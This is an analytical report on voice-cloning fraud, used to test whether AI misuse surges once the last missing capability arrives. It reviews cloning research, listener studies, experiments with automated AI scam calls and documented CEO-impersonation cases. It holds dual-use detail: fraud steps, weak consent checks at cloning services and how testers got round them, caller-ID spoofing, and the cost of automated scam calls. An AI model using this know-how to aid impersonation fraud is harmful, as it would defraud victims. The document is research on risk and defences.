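# Voice-cloning fraud as a test of whether misuse surges when the last missing capability arrives

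## The claim, and the steps a voice fraud needs

In voice-cloning fraud, a criminal uses software that copies a particular person's voice to trick someone into sending money. The caller usually poses as the head of a company and tells an employee to make a payment, or poses as a relative in trouble and urgently asks for money. Criminals ran both schemes by telephone in their own voices long before the software existed.

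That history makes the two frauds a useful test of the common idea that AI misuse stays low while one needed capability is missing and surges once it appears. This idea is called the last-bottleneck claim here, where a bottleneck is a step that a crime requires and that limits how often it succeeds. If the claim is right, and fraudsters lacked only the ability to copy a voice, fraud should have jumped once anyone could do it.

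"Anyone" is now close to literally true. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, identified the text, images and audio that past disinformation, extortion and fraud campaigns would each require, then measured how much computing it takes to generate them. Consumer-grade hardware could generate the material for nearly all the campaigns, including voice-cloning fraud. The study measured only computing, and most of a fraud consists of getting a victim to pick up the phone, believe the caller and pay.

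### How software copies a voice

Cloning software starts from a recording of the target speaker. One component reduces the recording to a compact numerical description of the voice, including its pitch, timbre and intonation. The user types a sentence, another component predicts how that voice would pronounce it, and a vocoder (a program that builds sound waves from such a prediction) produces the audio, even if the speaker never said those words. Early systems needed hours of clean recordings of each person. Later ones learn how voices differ from recordings of many speakers, so they can clone a new voice from a clip of a few seconds.

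This method produces prepared speech, which a fraudster can leave as a voicemail or play during a call. It cannot answer an unexpected question unless someone types a reply while the victim waits. In real-time voice conversion, a live person speaks and software changes their voice into that of the person being impersonated as they talk, keeping the words, so the caller can respond to whatever the victim asks. Every call still needs a person who speaks the right language and can act the part. In *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the UK AI Security Institute lists among its concerns synthetic audio that can interact with a victim, and AI agents that carry on criminal activity at scale without human oversight. Together, these would let a fraudster make such calls without a human caller.

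### The two frauds

Executive impersonation fraud means posing as a company's chief or another senior figure to get an employee to send money. It falls under business email compromise (BEC), the FBI's category for frauds that trick organisations into sending payments, by email alone or with supporting calls. Some BEC involves neither a voice nor an impersonated executive. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models a BEC attack by a lone amateur with a budget of up to $1,000, who gets in through phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving access) and changes the details on a genuine invoice. One of its real examples is a man who redirected $470,000 of invoices by impersonating a construction company's worker. A rise in BEC losses may therefore have nothing to do with voice cloning.

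Family-emergency fraud, also known as the grandparent or distress scam, means posing as a relative in trouble, or as someone acting for them, to get money quickly. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, the caller may have names and other details from social media or a relative's hacked email, and sometimes just guesses. The caller says that the matter is urgent, that only the victim can help, and sometimes that nobody else must know. The caller asks for payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card numbers, all of which are hard to reverse. Some callers pose as a lawyer, police officer or doctor dealing with the relative, and some clone the relative's voice from a short clip.

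The fake lawyer is another way to complete the same step. Nobody in the family knows what the lawyer sounds like, so the caller doesn't have to imitate a particular voice. An employee who has never spoken to the group's chief executive is in much the same position.

### The steps

Both frauds have six basic steps. The fraudster must choose a victim and a pretext, contact the victim, be believed, get the victim to comply, pass the payment checks, and move the money out of reach.

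Voice cloning mainly helps a fraudster to be believed. It does little to help the fraudster reach people, who may not answer the phone. Caller-ID spoofing, which makes a call display a number that the caller does not control, probably helps more with reaching people, and it also makes the caller more believable. A victim who believes the caller may still not comply. An accounts clerk may be quite sure that the chief executive is on the line and still refuse to pay without a second signature, and a convinced grandfather may ring his daughter first. The FTC advises people to hang up and ring the relative on a number they already know to be right, a call-back check that works equally well however good the imitation is.

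Once the victim agrees to pay, a bank or an employer may still delay the payment, cap it or ask for another approver. If the payment clears, the criminals must move the money through accounts they control or into cryptocurrency before anyone can recall it.

One variant deceives software instead of a person. Some banks use voiceprint authentication, which confirms a caller's identity by comparing their voice with a stored model of it. A close enough copy may pass this automated check without any story about a car crash or a secret deal.

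### A model of success rates

As arithmetic, the steps come to this:

expected loss = number of attempts × product of the steps' success rates × amount lost per success

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for cyber and biological misuse. Each rate is conditional, meaning it is the share of attempts that pass a step among those that passed every earlier step. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying these rates gives the exact chance that an attempt succeeds. This structure is an AND-gate because every step has to succeed. Where a step has alternative routes, the paper uses an OR-gate. For two independent routes with success rates *a* and *b*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A human actor and a cloned voice are alternative ways to convince a victim, but a caller usually gets one try at each victim,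 so the success rate of the better route is a safer guide than the combined rate.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the starting point. An attempt here covers everything after the fraudster has picked a victim and a pretext. The other five steps have success rates of 0.5 for reaching the victim, 0.1 for being believed, 0.2 for getting the victim to comply, 0.5 for passing the payment checks and 0.8 for getting the money away. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 0.4% per attempt. The table varies only the rates for belief and payment checks.

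| Illustrative case | Belief | Payment checks | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor imitation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Good human actor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Cloned voice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Cloned voice, stricter banks | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

If poor imitation was the best fraudsters could do, cloning multiplies their success rate by five. If human actors already reached 0.3, perhaps helped by a bad line and a frightened listener, cloning raises the success rate only from 1.2% to 2%. If banks then tighten their checks so that a fifth of payments clear instead of half, the rate falls to 0.8%, which is lower than the actors achieved before cloning but still double the rate for poor imitation.

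The old rate of belief also limits how much a better voice can help. The probability of belief cannot exceed 1, so a perfect voice could multiply success tenfold if the old rate was 0.1, but little more than threefold if it was 0.3. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates this by placing a harmful outcome behind a gate that actors need a ladder to climb. Each actor arrives with part of the ladder already built from money, skill, access and staff, and AI matters to the extent that it adds rungs the actor lacked.

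Anterola and colleagues observe that very large help with some steps may not raise overall success substantially while other steps still have very low success rates. This is true of the absolute increase, but a low rate at one step doesn't change the proportional increase. If only 1% of payments got past the bank, raising the chance that the victim believes the caller from 0.1 to 0.5 would still multiply overall success by five, from 0.008% to 0.04%. A later step would limit this growth only if it capped the number of frauds that could get through.

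A shortage of launderers is the obvious candidate for the remaining bottleneck. Suppose a group makes 1,000 calls a week and has accounts that can absorb six stolen payments before the banks close them. At a success rate of 0.4%, it lands four payments. At 2% it could land twenty, but it can only absorb six, so its takings rise by half, and 300 calls would be enough to earn the same amount. A shortage of callers would instead cap the number of attempts. Real-time voice conversion leaves that limit largely unchanged because each call still needs a capable speaker, but software that held its own conversations would lift it.

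Losses can also grow without any change in the success rate. Murray and colleagues split attempts into the number of criminals and the attempts each makes in a year. They also separate three kinds of uplift, meaning the advantage AI gives a wrongdoer over what they could already use. Efficacy uplift is a better chance of success, volume uplift is more attacks, and target uplift is access to larger, richer or better-defended victims. Across their nine scenarios, no single factor came out as the main driver. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which rest on the judgement of experts and of language models standing in for experts. The division is still useful, because a cloned voice that fooled no larger share of listeners could raise losses by letting the caller pose as the head of a bigger firm.

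All of this assumes that the other rates stay fixed, but in practice they would change. People who are convinced only by a near-perfect voice are probably warier than the rest, so more of them may refuse to pay. Alternatively, hearing a familiar voice in distress may make people more likely to comply as well as more likely to believe the call. The model doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

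### Who expects a surge, and who does not

*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the general argument for sudden arrival. It is about AI takeover, and responds to a view it attributes to the philosopher Will MacAskill, that gradual progress makes a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities unlikely. The essay argues that even if an underlying variable rises gradually, the outcome people care about can change suddenly when the variable crosses a threshold. In an example it takes from Andy Jones, engines improved steadily from 1700, but horses were unaffected for the first 120 years, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The essay adds that the late arrival of one capability is little comfort, because the others are highly developed by the time "the last puzzle piece" drops in. A closing note acknowledges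 that MacAskill also allows for very fast change, over months to years.

Voice fraud fits the puzzle-piece argument well, because fraudsters already had pretexts, call lists and ways to launder money when cloning arrived. The replacement of horses by engines is a less helpful precedent. It happened quickly, but that doesn't mean the amount of haulage jumped in the same years. Voice clones could replace human impersonators just as quickly while total fraud continued as before.

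Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made the forecast about fraud specifically. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025 of a "significant impending fraud crisis", because AI can imitate a voice well enough to pass security checks and move money. Fox Business headlined its report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'*. Altman was alarmed that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication. The argument for a sudden break is strongest in this case, where the cloned voice has to fool a machine rather than a person, but a bank can also end the problem by dropping the check.

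Safety policy often relies on a milder version of this claim. A research paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) discusses "tripwires", capabilities that would by default make a widely deployed model pose risks to society beyond existing ones, and offers its candidates as a starting point for argument. OpenAI's framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, sets its "High" level for cyber risk at a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The UK AI Security Institute tests whether criminal misuse has reached "inflection points". All three assume that there is a point worth watching for, though none implies that telephone fraud will surge.

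The gradual view comes mainly from people who study cybercrime as a business. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, compares a new crime to a start-up. It needs infrastructure, a way past the barriers to entry and then a way to scale, and it can be stalled by bottlenecks, defenders or a limited market. Removing one obstacle exposes the next. Their summary on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper adds that progress is slow because criminals cannot raise outside investment and have to fund new methods from their earnings.

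Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for AI adoption in a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Many people discussed AI, but its use was piecemeal and concentrated in trades that already relied on automation, such as manipulating search results and operating social-media bots, and in some romance scams and other social frauds. For much else, old ready-made scripts were still enough. They conclude that AI has brought an intensification of existing patterns "rather than a rupture". This is good evidence about forum users but weaker evidence about telephone fraud, because the study excluded organised crime groups, and a gang running a call centre has little reason to discuss its methods on a hacking forum.

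*AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), a report from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, describes criminal use of AI as at an early stage but accelerating substantially, with financial crime among the clearest cases. That assessment is consistent with both the view that misuse will surge and the view that it will grow slowly.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

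If cloned voices turn up in real cases but fraud does not obviously surge, the steps suggest several possible explanations, which should leave different patterns in the record.

| Explanation | Timing | Volume | Type of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning was the last bottleneck | A break soon after cheap, convincing tools appear | Impersonation losses pull away from other fraud | Growth where the victim knows the voice |
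| Substitutes already existed | No break | Clones replace human actors within a similar total | The same pretexts and victims as before |
| Another step still limits the crime | Losses move when that step eases, for example with a new way to pay | More cloned calls, without a matching rise in money lost | Growth where cashing out is easiest |
| Defenders adapted | A rise that stalls or reverses as checks tighten | More attempts, with a smaller share succeeding | A shift towards weaker banks, firms and payment channels |

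These can be true at the same time. In the last row of the worked example, a decent substitute and a defensive response each explain part of the modest result.

Early warnings paid least attention to substitutes, meaning other ways to commit the same fraud. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) reviewed a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone that warned of voice-cloning scams. It found that the paper clearly identified the threat but made little direct comparison with other technologies that might enable the same misuse. That comparison should also include human mimicry. Without a figure for what fraudsters could already do, nobody can say whether the chance of a target believing the caller was 0.1 or 0.3 before cloning.

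Loss totals alone can't show which explanation is right, because losses could stay flat if fraudsters already had good substitutes for cloning, if something else limited the fraud, or if defences worked. Data on attempts and success rates would distinguish these explanations. If defenders adapted, cloned calls would have increased while the share that succeeded fell. If human impersonators were already nearly as good as clones, success rates would have barely changed when cloning arrived. Failed calls often go unreported, so these data, though the most informative, are the least likely to exist.

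Slow adoption is a separate problem for testing the claim. Criminals may take years to learn a tool, fit it into a working scheme and sell it to others, so the surge could arrive late even if cloning was the last bottleneck. The early record would then show scattered cases from the more capable groups, followed by a climb once the method became available ready-made. This is plausible, but it could be used to explain away any year without a surge. A longer delay also makes it more likely that some other change, such as a faster payment system, caused the eventual rise. To be testable, the last-bottleneck claim needs a date from which cloning was both cheap and convincing, and a limit on how long adoption may take. Altman's "very soon", said in July 2025, provides a rough limit.

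## When cloned voices became good enough to deceive

Voice cloning worked in the laboratory years before it became cheap, and no one properly measured how well it fooled people until after that. The date that matters for fraud is when an ordinary criminal could first buy a convincing copy of someone's voice, which was well after the first impressive demonstrations.

### From research project to $5 a month

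In September 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published WaveNet, a neural network that builds a sound wave one sample at a time, 16,000 for every second of speech. It sounded better than Google's existing speech software but less convincing than a person, and it needed too much computing for everyday products. Google had made it 1,000 times faster by October 2017. Copying a particular person's voice was still laborious, and one DeepMind method from June 2018 needed around 50 hours of recordings to turn one speaker's voice into another's.

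In the same month, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cut the audio needed to clone a voice to about five seconds. The component that represents a voice was trained on speech from 18,000 people. Listeners rated how alike two clips sounded, from 1 to 5. On the cleaner of two sets of recordings, clones of new speakers scored 3.28 against the real person. Two real clips of one person scored 4.67, and clips of two different people of the same sex scored 2.25, so the clones' score was still slightly closer to the score for different people than to the score for the same person. The Google team used automatic speaker-verification software to confirm that the cloned speech was easy to distinguish from real voices, and offered this as a safety measure.

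Much better clones followed in less than five years. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described VALL-E, a Microsoft system trained on 60,000 hours of English from more than 7,000 speakers. It needed three seconds of audio and could carry over the emotion and room acoustics of the sample. On one of its two test sets, listeners rated its speech as natural as the real recordings. Its successor, *VALL-E 2* (2024), reached human parity on both. The test sets consist of people reading aloud, which is very different from the sobbing a scammer might fake when posing as a grandson.

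Some developers limited access to their voice-cloning systems. Microsoft described VALL-E without releasing the model, and Meta did the same with Voicebox in June 2023. In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which worked from a 15-second clip, but gave access only to a small group of partners.

By early 2024, a fraudster evidently didn't need a speech engineer to clone a voice. The start-up ElevenLabs had opened its speech tools to the public in January 2023, and *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) puts the price of its instant cloning at as little as $5 a month. The paper also describes how a political consultant paid a magician $150 to use it to fake President Biden's voice. In January 2024 the resulting call reached an estimated tens of thousands of New Hampshire Democrats and told them not to vote in the primary.

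Free software spread alongside the paid services. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) list several open-source tools that people run on their own machines and judge that recent ones have brought state-of-the-art quality to local models. When someone runs a tool locally, no provider can suspend their account or ask whether the person being cloned has consented.

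A commercial service can at least refuse a customer, but few tried very hard to prevent misuse. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* announced an assessment in which four of six services (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), these four only asked customers to declare, by ticking a box or something similar, that they had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reported that the testers easily got round this. Descript required a recorded statement of consent, which IT Brew described as easy to bypass. NBC Miami called it somewhat effective, because the statement was hard to fake without another cloning service. But needing another service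 is not much of an obstacle when four of them asked for little more than a ticked box. Barrington and colleagues see the same weakness in inaudible watermarks, since scammers would move to a service that didn't add them.

### What listeners can hear

Most listening experiments test whether people can tell if a voice is real, but a fraud victim is more likely to be wondering who is calling. Barrington and colleagues tested both. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people, from two recorded responses each, and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners who did not know that any of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the median listener said "same speaker" 83.3% of the time (approximately 80% in the paper's abstract). The median for two real clips of one person was 100%. The clones usually passed as the same speaker, but only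 26.6% of listeners judged every such pair that way, compared with 58.6% for the real pairs.

This experiment also has a rough baseline, which is rare in this literature. For each speaker, the researchers used software to find the most similar voice among the other people in the set. The median listener judged the speaker and the soundalike to be the same person 11.1% of the time. Clones clearly do better than chance resemblances, but the soundalikes weren't trying to imitate anyone and had no bad phone line or frightening story to help them. The 11% is therefore better read as a floor for human impersonators than as an estimate of a practised impersonator's success rate.

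A separate group of 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reported clones that sounded even closer to real speech. In October 2024, the researchers tested clones of 40 speakers, each made from about four minutes of audio, on groups of 50 British listeners. They also tested stock voices, ready-made artificial voices that don't copy a particular person. The table restates both papers' results as the share of voices that listeners took to be human.

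| Experiment | AI voices used | Listeners | AI voices judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | Clones | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, stock voices only | Stock | 50 | 41% | 81% |
| Lavan and colleagues, mixed set | Clones | 50 | 70% | 72% |
| Lavan and colleagues, mixed set | Stock | same 50 | 39% | 72% |

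Neither of Lavan and colleagues' clone experiments found a statistically significant gap between clones and real voices. This may be partly because the researchers had more audio to clone from, discarded faulty clips, and removed breaths and background noise from both the real and artificial recordings. Hearing clones also made listeners more likely to doubt genuine speech. They judged 81% of the real recordings human when the alternatives were stock voices, but only 62% of the same recordings human when the alternatives were clones.

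In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in scam calls. They wrote the openings of four calls, about a bank, a tax bill, a lottery and a prize, with the same "ums" and pauses for AI and human speakers. Twenty-two listeners each judged 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half of them AI, and got 37.5% right. This suggests that listeners couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Bhatti and colleagues overstate the result by calling it worse than chance. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which the analysis counted as an error, so 50% is the wrong benchmark. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight AI clips, and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. The study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may depend heavily on those particular voices. The AI voices were also stock ones,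 so the study doesn't measure impersonation.

Practice may not help people much in recognizing AI voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a 2026 experiment, found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to these voices but did not make the listeners any better at identifying them.

Conversation might help more. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found that median accuracy at telling real clips from AI ones was 56.7% for scripted speech and 76.7% for unscripted speech. Longer clips were also easier to judge, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. If they are right, a clone is hardest to detect in a short prepared message and easier to detect when the fraudster has to improvise.

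### A frightened listener on a poor line

A cloned voice is harder to detect on a real call than in a laboratory clip. Laboratory listeners know they are there to judge voices, and Barrington and colleagues expect less attentive people to be easier to fool. An ordinary phone line cuts off the higher frequencies and compresses the rest, which hides small faults in the audio. Fear also distracts the listener and makes an odd-sounding voice easier to explain.

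The caller ID also affects whether a scam call succeeds. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* reports a 2019 field experiment that tested ten versions of a fake scam call on 3,000 people at a university, none of whom were expecting one. Showing a false caller ID significantly increased the chance that they would reveal their Social Security number. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) combined false caller ID with voice cloning. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person volunteered a voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice that appeared to come from a number they trusted. The participants found the combination highly persuasive, especially for family emergencies. The study examined people's experiences and was too small to give a success rate, but it is the closest of these experiments to the real fraud.

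Other differences favour the victim. The listeners in the larger experiments had never met the speakers, whereas a mother has known her son's voice for decades. A fraudster may have only a noisy clip from social media, and may need the clone to cry or panic when the clip contains neither. Participants in an experiment also have no savings at stake.

The laboratory figures probably understate how often a listener on a real call would accept the voice, though they are weak evidence of how often that listener would pay. But the poor line, the panic and the false number also help a human impersonator, perhaps more, since a human imitation has more faults to hide. A clone's advantage over a good actor on real calls is therefore likely much smaller than the gap between 83% and 11%.

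### Calls without a human caller

Automated calling could remove a separate limit, the number of people willing and able to make the calls. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested automated voice phishing, or "vishing", on 240 people who played the secretary of an invented company. Software called each participant three times, and in one of the calls it tried to obtain confidential information such as a password. Overall, 52% of participants disclosed the information, including 77% of those who had received no warning and 33% of those who knew that fraudsters had already targeted the company by phone. Each scam call cost about $0.39, or between $0.50 and $1.16 per success, depending on how wary the participants were.

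The callers used stock voices and were not very convincing. In a quarter of calls, the average pause before a reply was longer than 2.1 seconds. After learning that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had recognised this immediately or after a few exchanges, though hindsight may have inflated that figure. Even so, the figure and the success rate together suggest that many participants gave secrets to a caller they thought was a machine. The secrets were fictional, which must have made this easier, but companies also use automated callers for legitimate business. Of the 116 participants who withheld the information, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email.

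*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) reports an overall success rate of 36%, ranging from 20% to 60% by type of scam, at a cost of under $0.75 per success. The rate mainly reflects whether the software could finish the job, not the share of people deceived. One scam required 26 actions on a bank's website. Most failures came from mishearing details such as a username.

The newest and largest study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, July 2026), gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call, using six AI voice systems and human callers for comparison. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The most successful scenario was a sister in distress with a cloned voice, at 36.1%. But the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, also reports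 32.6% for a human voice asking for a donation and 24.1% for a human-voiced version of the grandparent scam. These scenarios used different scripts, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of cloning, but they suggest that a stranger with a good story can get most of the compliance that a cloned relative's voice does. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than anything else the study measured, whether or not participants thought the caller was human.

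By then, some AI voices sounded about as human as real people. In neutral recordings that involved no scam, listeners rated two AI voices, one from the conversational voice model Sesame and one cloned with ElevenLabs, as human-like as a real speaker. Participants in the study correctly labelled 70.3% of AI voices, but they recognised human callers as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, so they seem to have been suspicious of all voices rather than good at detecting AI.

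Heiding and colleagues think the main danger is AI's low cost. They estimate that three of the AI systems would earn a fraudster $1 to $3 an hour, while a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour. That comparison overstates the AI systems' advantage, because a scam call centre need not pay US wages. The profits are also small. Building the system would cost about $16,120 in an engineer's time, which would take between 226 and 655 days of continuous calling to recover. The income estimates rest on what people said they would or might do after hearing a recording, so actual earnings could easily be lower, though cheaper or better models would raise them.

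Evidence from text scams suggests that criminals will use automation once it is profitable. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared an AI agent with human operators in week-long text conversations like those romance fraudsters use to build trust. Participants complied with 46% of the agent's requests, a significantly higher rate than for the humans' requests. Its interviews with 145 insiders indicated that scam organisations already use language models widely, and that 87% of their labour is routine conversation that could be automated. However, a caller, unlike a text scammer, cannot take a minute to answer without arousing suspicion.

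### Dating the change

Convincing prepared clips became cheap to make during 2023, when public services were selling voice cloning. By January 2024, an amateur had used one of these services to make the fake Biden call. The evidence on quality comes slightly later, from October 2024 tests in which listeners could barely distinguish clones from real voices. A comparison with fraud losses can therefore treat 2019 to 2022 as the period before cheap cloning, 2023 as a transition year, and 2024 onwards as the period after. Fraudsters may have used a few clones before 2023, but those would have taken more skill or money.

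Convincing live conversation came later than convincing prepared clips and is harder to date. Automated callers with stock voices were cheap by 2024, but their pauses and odd rhythm often revealed that they were automated. By July 2026 the best voices matched human ones in recordings. None of these experiments measured the quality or delay of real-time voice conversion, in which a human caller does the talking, and the larger ones did not test a cloned voice in an unscripted call. Convincing live impersonation probably became cheap between 2024 and mid-2026, but this estimate is much less certain than the one for prepared clips.

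Cloned voices became good enough to deceive gradually, partly because short samples, good quality and low prices arrived at different times. In 2018, five seconds of audio was enough to clone a voice, but the results were poor. Research systems were producing good clones by early 2023, and companies that had little to do with those systems brought prices down. How good a clone had to be also depended on the listener. An accounts clerk who had heard the chief executive speak twice might have believed the 2018 version, while a daughter might still detect a much better clone of her parent's voice. So even if voice was the last bottleneck, fraud figures should rise over a year or two from 2023, starting with victims who barely knew the voice.

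## Executive fraud before cloning, and the first suspected clones

The French call executive impersonation "fake president" fraud. The person most associated with it is Gilbert Chikli, a Franco-Israeli conman whom French courts have convicted twice. His cases give some idea of what fraudsters could achieve with human voices.

### Fake presidents and a fake minister

At Chikli's first trial, a former director of the bank Crédit Lyonnais explained how she came to hand €1 million to a stranger in the bathroom of a Paris bar. The Local reported that a man had phoned her, claiming to be the bank's president, and said that a secret-service agent would soon contact her and that she should do everything the agent asked. The "agent" then told her he was investigating money laundering and terrorism and needed money to dismantle a criminal network. Sitbon (2020) recounted in the Jewish Chronicle that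 Chikli had fled to Israel in 2009 and that a French court sentenced him in absentia to seven years in 2015.

The imitation of the president had to last for only one call. The man who asked for the money was posing as a stranger, like the fake lawyer in a family-emergency fraud, so he did not have to copy anyone's voice.

In 2015 and 2016, a gang posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked politicians, executives and religious figures to help pay for secret operations by the French state. Sometimes a member appeared by video in a silicone mask, sitting at a fake official desk with flags and a portrait of President Hollande. The gang approached more than 150 people and three paid, according to the Monaco Tribune (2020). The BBC's *Le Drian case* put the takings at more than €55 million and named the Aga Khan, the spiritual leader of Ismaili Muslims, among the victims.

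In March 2020, a Paris court sentenced Chikli to 11 years in prison and a €2 million fine, and his associate Anthony Lasarevitsch to 7 years and a €1 million fine. Chikli denied being the mastermind or the man in the mask. That September, an appeal court ruled that the two men had masterminded the fraud. It cut Chikli's prison term to 10 years and upheld Lasarevitsch's, Courthouse News reported.

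At most 2% of the targets paid, but the three that did lost an average of about €18 million each, so a gang could profit even if nearly every attempt failed. Le Drian was a public figure whose voice the targets could have heard on television, yet the gang succeeded with a human impersonator. Executive impersonation therefore didn't require software that could copy a voice.

These cases are weaker evidence of how many criminals could have done the same. Few fraudsters can hold a billionaire's attention while wearing a rubber mask, and the Le Drian case is famous partly because it made so much money. Voice cloning could still matter a great deal if it let less talented callers attempt this kind of fraud.

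### The UK energy firm, March 2019

The first widely reported fraud attributed to a cloned voice was much smaller. One Friday afternoon in March 2019, the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone he believed was his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a supplier in Hungary within the hour, supposedly to avoid late-payment fines. The bank details came by email. The British executive found the request "rather strange", but he recognised the voice and paid.

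The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) describes two more calls that day. In the first, the fraudsters claimed that the parent company had reimbursed the money. In the second, the supposed boss asked for another payment. The reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number, so the executive became suspicious and did not pay again. The fraudsters probably invented the reimbursement to make a second payment seem safe, but the executive could check whether it had arrived.

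The Daily Herald's *An AI first*, a syndicated Washington Post story, adds that the executive then rang his real boss, and that the impostor called while the two were talking. This exposed the fraud, but the first payment had already gone from the Hungarian account to Mexico and then to other places. The police investigation ended without identifying any suspects.

The claim that the fraudsters used AI comes from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, mainly its fraud expert Rüdiger Kirsch. The British executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Kirsch had also copied his own voice with a commercial product and thought the result sounded real. His experiment showed that a clone was possible, but a good human impersonator could also have produced a voice the executive recognised. Euler Hermes did not know which program the fraudsters had used. Nobody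 recorded the call, so independent experts cannot examine it.

*The State of Deepfakes (2019)*, a report by the detection company Deeptrace, reviewed this and similar cases later that year and found "no concrete evidence" that the audio was synthetic. Deeptrace's business depended on people worrying about deepfakes, which makes its caution somewhat more credible. Euler Hermes sells fraud insurance and, according to Fortune (2019), publicised the case to raise awareness. But it paid this claim in full and had no obvious reason to invent the use of AI.

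The two executives had spoken directly several times, which does favour a clone, since a stranger with a German accent might not have been convincing enough. But the impostor held a conversation, which was hard to do with a clone in 2019. In a July 2020 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman described fraudsters controlling a cloned voice with a keyboard. Saurabh Shintre, a researcher at the security company Symantec, told the Washington Post that thieves explained away delays and glitches by claiming to be in a lift, in a car or rushing for a flight. Neither newspaper reported any such excuse, or any strange pause, in this case.

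### The $35 million transfer, January 2020

The other well-known early case involved more than a hundred times as much money. In October 2021, US government lawyers asked a federal court in Washington for permission to collect bank records for prosecutors in Dubai, and the case became public when Forbes found the request and reported on it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner’s Appointment* (2021) gives the Emirati authorities' account. On 15 January 2020, a company's branch manager took a call that appeared to come from headquarters. The caller, who sounded like the company's director, said by phone and email that the company was about to acquire another business and that a lawyer named Martin Zelner would coordinate the purchase. "Zelner" then sent the manager several emails, including a letter of authorisation from the director.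 The manager transferred $35 million to several accounts at "Zelner's" request.

At least 17 people were involved in moving the money. Emirati investigators traced about $416,000 of it, just over 1%, to two accounts at a bank in the United States, so they needed American help.

Later accounts disagree about who the victim was. Dark Reading's *Deepfake Audio Nabs $35M in Corporate Heist* (2021) placed the company in the United Arab Emirates, but the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the same article under an incident involving a Hong Kong bank manager. ICAEW's *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025), from the accountancy body for England and Wales, describes the victim as the branch manager of an Emirati bank. The court filing refers only to a "Victim Company" and gives neither its country nor its business. Dubai prosecutors were investigating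 money laundering, but that doesn't prove the company was Emirati. The usual description of the case as a bank fraud is also uncertain, because a "branch manager" doesn't have to work for a bank.

The filing mentions the cloning in one sentence, which says the Emirati investigation "revealed" the use of "deep voice" technology to simulate the director's voice. It cites no recording, seized software or confession. The American lawyers were asking for bank records, so they did not need to prove how the caller had produced the voice.

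The evidence is still somewhat better than in the British case. Police who have identified suspects can question them and search their computers, while an insurer depends largely on what its client remembers. The Emirati investigators may have found cloning software, or they may have heard that the caller sounded like the director and drawn the same conclusion as Kirsch.

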